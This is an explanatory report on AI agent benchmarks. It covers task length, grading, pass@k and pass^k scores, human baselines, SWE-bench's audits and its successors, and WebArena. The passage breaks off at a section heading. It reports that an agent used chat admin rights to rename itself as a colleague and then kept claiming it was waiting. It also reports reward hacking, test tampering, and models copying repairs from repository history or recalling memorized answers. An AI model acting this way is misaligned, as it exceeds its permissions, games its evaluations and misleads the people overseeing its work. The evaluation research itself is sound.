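# How well AI agents do long tasks: measured success on software bugs, web navigation, household robots and hours-long test suites

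## What counts as an agent, a long task and a success

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in a loop. It acts through a software tool or a robot body, receives the result, and acts again. Researchers test agents on tasks in which many actions depend on one another, such as fixing a bug in a program, changing a booking on a website or tidying a simulated house. These tests, called benchmarks, have grown longer as agents have improved. In 2023, a typical website task in a benchmark took a person about two minutes. By 2025, one benchmark consisted of freelance projects that had taken the median professional more than eleven hours.

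Each benchmark scores an agent's work with a number, usually a percentage. The same percentage can mean quite different things, depending on how the benchmark measures task length and success and which people it uses for comparison.

### The loop

A model on its own only turns text or images into text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, passes it the instruction, executes the commands it writes, returns the output and stops the run. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of about 1,500 papers, use "agent" for the model and its prompting. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use it for the model and harness together. The second definition is better for interpreting scores, because a score always reflects both. Chen and colleagues note that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

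Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. When the run ended, after 98 actions and 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had the wrong name.

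### Four meanings of "long"

That task required only a handful of actions: find the right person, ask, copy and start. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions required to get from the starting state to completion, whoever attempts it. By this definition the task has a short horizon, although the realized length of this attempt was 98 actions.

Repeated failures can make a run's realized length much greater than the number of operations the task requires. Suppose a booking requires twenty operations, the last ten of which fill in and send a form. The site rejects the agent's date format six times, and the agent redoes the whole form each time before succeeding on the seventh attempt. The run has taken 10 + 7 × 10 = 80 operations. Wang and colleagues also use an example of twenty operations growing to eighty to warn that realized length often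 reflects error. Because runs that go wrong are often longer, a chart of success against realized length would slope downward even if every task required the same number of operations.

Human working time is a third measure, and it allows comparison between tasks that have no common unit of "step". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on each task and then measures how an agent's success changes with that time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a person two hours, and the agent's running time may be different. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also does not count work as one long task if it divides trivially into short ones,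 so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The remaining measure is the agent's own clock time, which depends on both the number of steps and the speed of each, so a time limit partly measures how fast a company's servers respond. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to three hours per task at a computer's command line. The slowest model, Hunyuan hy4, took 141 seconds per step, and the fastest took 23. Hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than the 68 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol needed, but it could not complete 80 steps in three hours. A one-hour limit would have moved it from fourth place to ninth.

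Task length is also different from context length, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model with a short context can still work through a long task if its harness summarises the work as it goes.

### Who decides that the task is done

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For programming work it is usually a set of tests that the agent cannot see, as in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a command-line test, shows agents a few simple public checks but bases most of the score on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, so a program that only fits the visible examples scores low.

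For tasks on websites and desktops, the grader usually checks the final state of the site or computer. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. If the task is to ask the forum whether you need a car in New York, a program fetches the newest post and checks where it appeared and what it contains. If the task is a question, the grader instead compares the agent's answer with a reference, using a language model when answers are loosely worded. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 134 checking functions for 369 desktop tasks. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for simulated household robots, the simulator checks whether each condition listed for a task holds.

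Checking the end state gives credit for any route to the goal, but the checks can miss damage along the way. Had the agent in the chat example eventually copied the repository and started the server, a grader that looked only for those two things would have passed it, renamed account and all. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, guard against this in 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Their grader checks for the required changes to the company's records and for the absence of others. Each check $c_i$ yields 0 or 1, and the verdict is the product

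$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m,$$

so one failed check fails the task.

Some work can't be graded by a script. The projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) include architecture, product design and video. Trained evaluators compare the agent's files with those a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

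### Ten runs, four scores

The plainest score is the success rate: the share of attempts that meet the whole goal, normally with one attempt per task. Partial credit instead gives each attempt a value between 0 and 1. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the rules, a failed attempt scores the fraction of goal conditions that hold at the end, and Stanford, which runs the contest, ranks entrants by the average with this credit included. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench allows sub-goals to have different weights:

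$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the score on sub-goal $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. An attempt counts as a success at $R \geq 0.95$, slightly short of perfection.

Scores depend heavily on the grading method. On 30 tasks in the second edition, agents averaged 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. The higher figure does not mean that agents did 65% of the work, because the sub-goals they missed may have been the hard ones.

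Repeated attempts allow two further scores. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds goes by the name pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter counterpart, pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. With $n$ recorded attempts at a task, of which $c$ succeeded, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

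Both formulas give the share of all possible choices of $k$ attempts from the $n$ that qualify. The benchmark score is the average of this share over all tasks.

A hypothetical agent attempts one task ten times. The task has five equally weighted sub-goals. The agent meets all five in six attempts, and meets 4, 4, 3 and 1 of them in the other four.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6 of 10 attempts | 60% |
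| Partial credit | (6 × 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 1) of 50 sub-goals | 84% |
| At least one success in three (pass@3) | 1 − 4/120 | 97% |
| Three successes in three (pass^3) | 20/120 | 17% |

Of the 120 ways to pick three attempts from ten, four contain only failures and twenty contain only successes. Cubing the success rate would give 22% for the last row, but this method gives too high a result on average when the rate comes from a small sample. A small sample can also make an estimate too low. An agent that fails all ten attempts gets a pass@k of zero for every $k$, although, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, its true chance of success need not be zero.

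All four numbers are correct, and each suits a different use. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try three times and keep the version that works, so the relevant figure is 97%. An insurer whose agent must handle the same kind of claim correctly every time should look at the 17%. Measured gaps can be as wide. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in twenty attempts on 89% of the business tasks and in all twenty on 11%.

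A reader can't calculate pass@3 or pass^3 from a benchmark's average success rate. An agent that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four also has a success rate of 60%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%.

### Compared with whom?

A human baseline is the success rate or completion time of people who attempt the same tasks as the agent under stated conditions. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues gave 170 tasks to five computer science graduate students, who completed 78% of them and took an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or the work incomplete. Xie and colleagues later gave 100 WebArena tasks to computer science students and measured a success rate of 88%. An agent that completed 83% of tasks would therefore exceed the first human baseline but not the second.

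Prior knowledge of the project has a larger effect. Kwa and colleagues took real problems from a METR code repository and timed both the staff who maintained it and skilled outside contractors. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the set of problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's task lengths come from people without prior knowledge of the project, so they are closer to the times of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of an experienced employee.

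Pay also affects the result. METR offered contractors bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues concluded that this rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Contractors could bill up to eight hours per task, but the task length at which they succeeded half the time was only about an hour and a half, which the researchers consider artificially low. The researchers also calculate task times from successful attempts only. This probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the people who tried them succeeded.

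Human baselines also differ in the tools people can use. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for businesses, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and permission to use Anthropic's coding assistant. This baseline measures people working with AI, which may be the realistic comparison in 2026 but differs from WebArena's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, and any difference between their test and the AI's.

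For household robots, the human time comes from people steering the robot by remote control. The robot's time limit is a multiple of the average duration of these demonstrations, which was 2 in 2025 and 1.5 in 2026.

### Three ways a score can mislead

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test problems or their solutions, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to prevent this.

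A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer rank them. Kwa and colleagues observe that benchmarks are saturating faster and faster.

Reward hacking means passing the grader without doing the task, for instance by finding the hidden answers or tampering with the tests. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of it in its runs, and human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs.

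### The main tests

The table lists the main tests by kind of work. The average demonstration time for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge comes from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), a report on the second-place entry.

| Test | Task type | Human time | Grader | Human baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in open-source software | Annotators' estimates | Automatic tests | Estimated times only | Kwa and colleagues |
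| WebArena | 812 website errands | Mean 110 seconds | Answer or site state | 78% success | Zhou and colleagues |
| OSWorld | 369 desktop tasks | Median 112 seconds | Scripts that check the final state | 72% success | Xie and colleagues |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge 2026 | 100 simulated household tasks | Mean 352 seconds | Goal conditions in the simulator | Remote-control demonstrations | *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* |
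| METR's 2025 task suite | 170 software and research tasks | 1 second to 30 hours | Automatic score against a threshold | Times of successful people, some estimates | Kwa and colleagues |
| RE-Bench (part of METR's suite) | 7 machine-learning research problems | 8 hours, fixed | Automatic score by degree | Mean score after 7–9 hours | Kwa and colleagues |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 command-line tasks | No timing; agents get 3 hours | Hidden checks with partial credit | Reference solutions | Li and colleagues |
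| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Median 11.5 hours | Human judges | The professional's own work | Mazeika and colleagues |

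## Fixing software bugs: SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench measures whether an AI system can fix bugs in real software. Each task comes from a bug report that programmers have already resolved, and hidden tests are used to check whether the system's fix works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 2,294 such tasks, of which the best model tested solved 1.96%. By June 2026, the top score on a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks was 95.5%. Meanwhile, reviewers found that many of the tasks were unfair and that models had memorized some of the answers. Project maintainers also rejected many fixes that had passed the tests.

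### From a closed bug report to a task

Open-source projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, keep a public record of their repairs. A user opens an issue, which reports a bug or requests a feature. A programmer responds with a pull request, which proposes changes to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Many pull requests also add tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer.

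Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each one's new tests on the code without the repair and with it, and kept it as a task only if at least one test failed without the repair and passed with it. They also discarded tasks that would not install or run, which left 2,294.

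The AI system receives the text of the issue and the old code. It doesn't see the pull request or the tests. Its answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. A task has nine of these on average, though most tasks have only one.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the original repair, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. A typical task has about fifty.

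Every test must pass, and there is no partial credit.

Much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit. The average project has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, while the average original repair changed 33 lines in one or two files.

### One task worked through

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that SymPy's `kernS` function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` with an error that the variable `kern` had been "referenced before assignment", meaning the program used the variable before giving it a value.

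An agent could proceed as follows:

1. It searches the code for `kernS` and finds it in the file that the user's example imports.
2. It runs the example and gets the same crash.
3. It reads the function. The failing line checks whether the text contains `kern`, but for this input the program has skipped the step that gives `kern` a value.
4. It edits the function so that the check happens only when `kern` has a value.
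5. It runs the example again, runs the project's existing tests and submits the patch.

The hidden test then calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). The test is fair because the issue contains the same input and any correct fix will pass, however the agent wrote it.

### How 500 tasks became SWE-bench Verified

Other tasks were much less fair. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had reported that a setting called `copy` did nothing. The hidden test requires the program to display a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the programmers agreed on while discussing the pull request. The agent never sees that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

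OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a correct solution. If any of the three gave a 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem, OpenAI dropped the task. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject correct solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions.

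About 540 tasks passed the review. OpenAI kept as many of the longest ones as it could, chose the rest at random and released 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. A larger share of easy tasks could explain some of that difference. But the success rate also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

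The time estimates come from the same developers, who judged how long a programmer would need to decide on a solution and write it.

| Estimated time | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 |
| Over 1 hour | 45 |

For 91% of the benchmark's tasks, the repair should take a person an hour or less. These times were estimated, not measured, and they assume the engineer can find the solution. OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would fail to solve some of the tasks, but did not test this.

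### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The first SWE-bench results came from models working without an agent's tools. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote one patch without running any code. At one setting, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Later systems could search the code themselves, run it and try again, so the early gains came from better software around the models as well as better models.

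The best models scored 40–52% on SWE-bench Verified in early 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9%, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's best model and 76.2% for Google's (VentureBeat, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*). Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to a table R&D World compiled from developers' documents in June 2026.

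| Date | Test | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2, without an agent loop | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | Best agent on the leaderboard | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | Verified | Best models | 40–52% | METR |
| November 2025 | Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | VentureBeat |
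| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | R&D World |

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers stop using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

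The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI judged that these flaws made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
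| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, shows how an overly narrow test can reject a correct repair. A user wanted the tool's diagrams to show each variable's type where the code stated it. The programmer who added this feature put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports at the start. If an agent produces correct diagrams but gives its function another name, or doesn't create a separate function at all, Python reports an import error before running any of the tests in the file, and the grader records a failure.

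Another SymPy task has tests that are too wide. The original pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, but the task description covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, so if all were impossible, a model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% was already close to that limit, which would explain why progress had slowed.

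### Answers from memory

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a setting named `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a setting of this name in about version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from the project's public release notes.

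OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the set. GPT-5 had the description, the original repair and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns to find out what the other model remembered. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much of the answer. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for a Django login bug after seeing a fragment of the description.
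- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one repair had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification code and gave details of the bug and its repair, down to the line numbers.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It is much weaker evidence of how much memory raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples without a count of affected tasks, and a model may have been able to solve a problem without having seen the answer. OpenAI still concluded that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and no longer showed meaningful improvement in real-world ability.

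Anthropic's checks suggest that this conclusion may be too sweeping. ddxgz's *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote in which Anthropic acknowledges that its memorization screens flag some problems in its SWE-bench tests. According to the footnote, Claude Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 by the same margin when those problems were excluded. ddxgz points out that Anthropic did not identify the flagged problems or give the score without them, so outsiders can't check the claim.

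The later scores are hard to explain by skill at fixing bugs alone. At 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 failed about 22 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Some of these passes may be legitimate. A task that o3 sometimes failed was not necessarily impossible, and a stronger model may be better at guessing function names from a project's naming conventions. But a model that has memorized the original fix can also pass these tests, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the score alone.

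### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps the method of hidden tests from real repairs but makes the tasks larger. Every Pro task needs a change of at least ten lines, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need only one or two. The average original solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files. The tasks include new features as well as bugs, and the code is in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

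Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from startups | Private, with published scores |

The open-source projects all have licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. The code is still on the internet, however, so the startups' private code offers better protection against this.

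The researchers also tried to prevent the unfair failures seen in the earlier benchmark. People rewrote each description, added a list of requirements that matched the hidden tests and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. The Pylint task would have been fair if its description had included the name `get_annotation`. These additions make the work less like ordinary programming, where part of the job is finding out what the user wants.

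Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1% on the benchmark's public set at launch, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. On the startups' code, Opus 4.1 scored only 17.8%. Larger changes and unfamiliar code probably both contributed to these drops, but the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

Test conditions also affected the scores. Scale Labs now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the same public tasks, at its high reasoning setting. Some runs on the leaderboard had a spending cap and a limit of 50 turns, while others had no cap and a limit of 250 turns. The original 23% is therefore a poor measure of what GPT-5 could do with more time and money.

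Scores then rose quickly, but the highest ones come from model developers. In Scale's own tests, Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 61.5% (± 3.1 points), followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%. *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a guide from Morph, which sells coding tools, lists developers' results as of November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest of these, 89.9%, and Claude Fable 5 has 80.0%. The 28-point gap between the top scores on the two lists reflects different models as well as different scaffolds and limits.

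### Wrong verdicts and copied repairs in Pro

Two companies audited SWE-bench Pro's grading in 2026. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, published its results in May. It ran ten agent configurations three times each on 30 Pro tasks and used an AI judge to check the grader's verdicts. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, about a third of the verdicts were wrong. The grader rejected a correct solution in 24% of attempts and accepted an incorrect one in 8.5%.

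These numbers are less precise than they look, because the 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks and one bad test can produce 30 wrong verdicts. The AI judge can also make mistakes, and Datacurve benefits if people lose confidence in Pro.

OpenAI's larger audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, supports the general finding. It covers all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed those. AI agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of all 731). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken, which could be too low because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

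The faults included over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, despite efforts to prevent them. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that ambiguities or over-narrow tests made 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Datacurve also found that wrongful rejections were nearly three times as common as wrongful passes.

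Subtracting the lenient tests from each of OpenAI's two totals leaves 23–25% of the set with faults that make a task harder to pass. A model that failed all of those tasks and passed the rest would score 75–77%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9%, well above that, just as Mythos 5's score on Verified was above the limit implied by the earlier audit. A faulty task is not always impossible, but there is direct evidence that some models found the answers.

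A code project normally contains a history of its changes, which can include the repair that the agent is supposed to write. A researcher at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports that the model had retrieved an existing repair from the public record in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor deleted the history and blocked internet access, the score fell by 14 points. This drop is much smaller than the share of copied answers, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without copying. But 14 points is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

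Some developers' models try to recover the repair from the repository's history more often than others, which makes comparisons less fair. Claude Opus 4.6 tried this in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%, compared with about 1% for Google's Gemini models, according to a summary by AI Engineer (2026) of a talk from Datacurve. This differs from contamination because the model finds the answer during the test rather than in its training data. A benchmark's operators can prevent it by removing the history and the internet connection, but they can't remove answers the model memorized in training.

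OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), less than five months after making it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticize the benchmark, since its GPT-5.5 was more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best models on it. But the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models were copying repairs (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). Scale still publishes the Pro leaderboard.

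Developers have started to report results on other tests for their newest models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3% on the same test. DeepSWE uses newly written tasks, so there is no public fix for a model to reproduce from training data or look up. GPT-5.5 led on DeepSWE with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model, although it had trailed on Pro.

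### Would the maintainers accept the repair?

Even a fair test checks only what the software does. Maintainers also have to read the new code, keep it working for years and make sure it fits the rest of the project. METR therefore asked maintainers to review fixes that had passed the automatic grader.

Four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each pull request. They were asked to accept it or request changes as they would in real life, but to overlook missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

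The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in their standards or change them over time. Most of the rejected repairs were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68%. If maintainers would accept an agent's repairs for 34% of the tasks, for example, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader, compared with 35 points lower before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that pass the tests, even after allowing for how strictly they judge repairs written by people.

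The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Poor code quality:** the code was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the repair solved the problem but broke another part of the program.
- **Failure to fix the problem:** the repair did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own, although it had passed every test.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting repairs varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more repairs that didn't properly fix the issue. More of Claude Opus 4's rejected repairs had only stylistic problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fewer of these problems. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

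Maintainers might have used lower standards if they could have asked for corrections. A human programmer usually gets comments and submits an improved version, while each agent had one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The review conditions were also artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks.

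METR's results also differ from OpenAI's on over-strict tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the grader, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task whose tests had rejected a valid repair. The sample was small and not random, and its three projects did not include SymPy, Pylint or Django, the sources of OpenAI's examples. The difference suggests that wrongful rejections may be concentrated in certain projects.

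The gap matters when people convert scores into the length of work an agent can do. METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes by the automatic grader's standard, but about 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test score, but this evidence mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

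Newer models still show a gap between working code and good code. Senior SWE-Bench is a benchmark that gives one score for passing its basic checks and a lower one for solutions that also meet standards of design and taste. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports both for July 2026:

| Model | Basic checks | Basic checks and good design | Share of working solutions with good design |
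|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. GPT-5.5 ranks first if the code only has to work and last if it also has to be well designed. The figures can't be compared directly with METR's because the tasks differ and an automatic judge assesses the design.

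### What a high score shows

An agent that scores 95% on Verified can usually find a fault in a large Python project from a clear description and make a small change that passes the tests. No model could do this reliably in 2023. The audits give reason to doubt the last several points of the score and small differences between models, but they don't suggest that the whole rise came from memory or copying. The most useful evidence on this is Cursor's experiment, in which Opus 4.8 kept most of its score when it could no longer look up the repairs.

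The score is weaker evidence of how much of a programmer's job an agent could take over. Agents in these tests don't have to decide which bugs matter, question the user about a vague report or respond to a reviewer. Most of the tasks are also short. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 much longer software tasks, on which agents process an average of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. In June 2026, when the best models scored 95% on Verified, leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the SWE-Marathon tasks. Reward hacking occurred in 13.8% of the attempts.

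## Using websites and desktop programs: WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena and OSWorld test whether agents can use software designed for people. WebArena consists of copies of working websites, and OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop computer. The best WebArena score rose from 14% in 2023 to 74% in early 2026. The best OSWorld score rose from 12% in 2024 to 90% in August 2026, compared with 72% for human testers. Scores have been much lower on live websites and on desktop work that takes a skilled person more than an hour.

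### Copies of real websites

Zhou and colleagues chose the sites by sorting about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into types. They built a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum filled with posts from Reddit, a GitLab site where programmers share code, and the administration pages of an online store. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad, an offline copy of English Wikipedia and some user manuals. Whoever runs the test hosts all the sites and can reset them to the same starting state. The sites don't change their layout between runs or require visitors to prove they are human.

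WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. For example, changing the site names in "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" makes a new task. In some tasks, the agent has to find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others, it has to find a certain page or change something on a site. A few tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct response is to say so.

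In the first experiments, the model read each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline that gives every link, button and text box a number. To press a button, it wrote a command such as `click [1582]`, and the scaffold executed the command and returned the new page. A run could last up to 30 steps, but it ended early if the model repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page.

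### One task on three sites

One of the longer tasks asks for a route around Pittsburgh's art museums. The agent must save the route in a repository on the GitLab site, in the README file that introduces the project. It could go wrong at each stage:

1. The agent opens Wikipedia and collects the names of the city's art museums. It may overlook one on a long page or include a museum of another kind.
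2. It looks up each museum on the map and works out a short route. It may confuse two places with similar names or drop a museum while comparing distances.
3. It goes to GitLab, finds the right repository and writes the route into the README. It may edit the wrong repository, or type the route and leave without saving it.

The grader then reads the repository. An agent fails if it planned a perfect route but didn't save it, or if it missed a museum on Wikipedia but did everything else correctly.

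### From 14% to 74%

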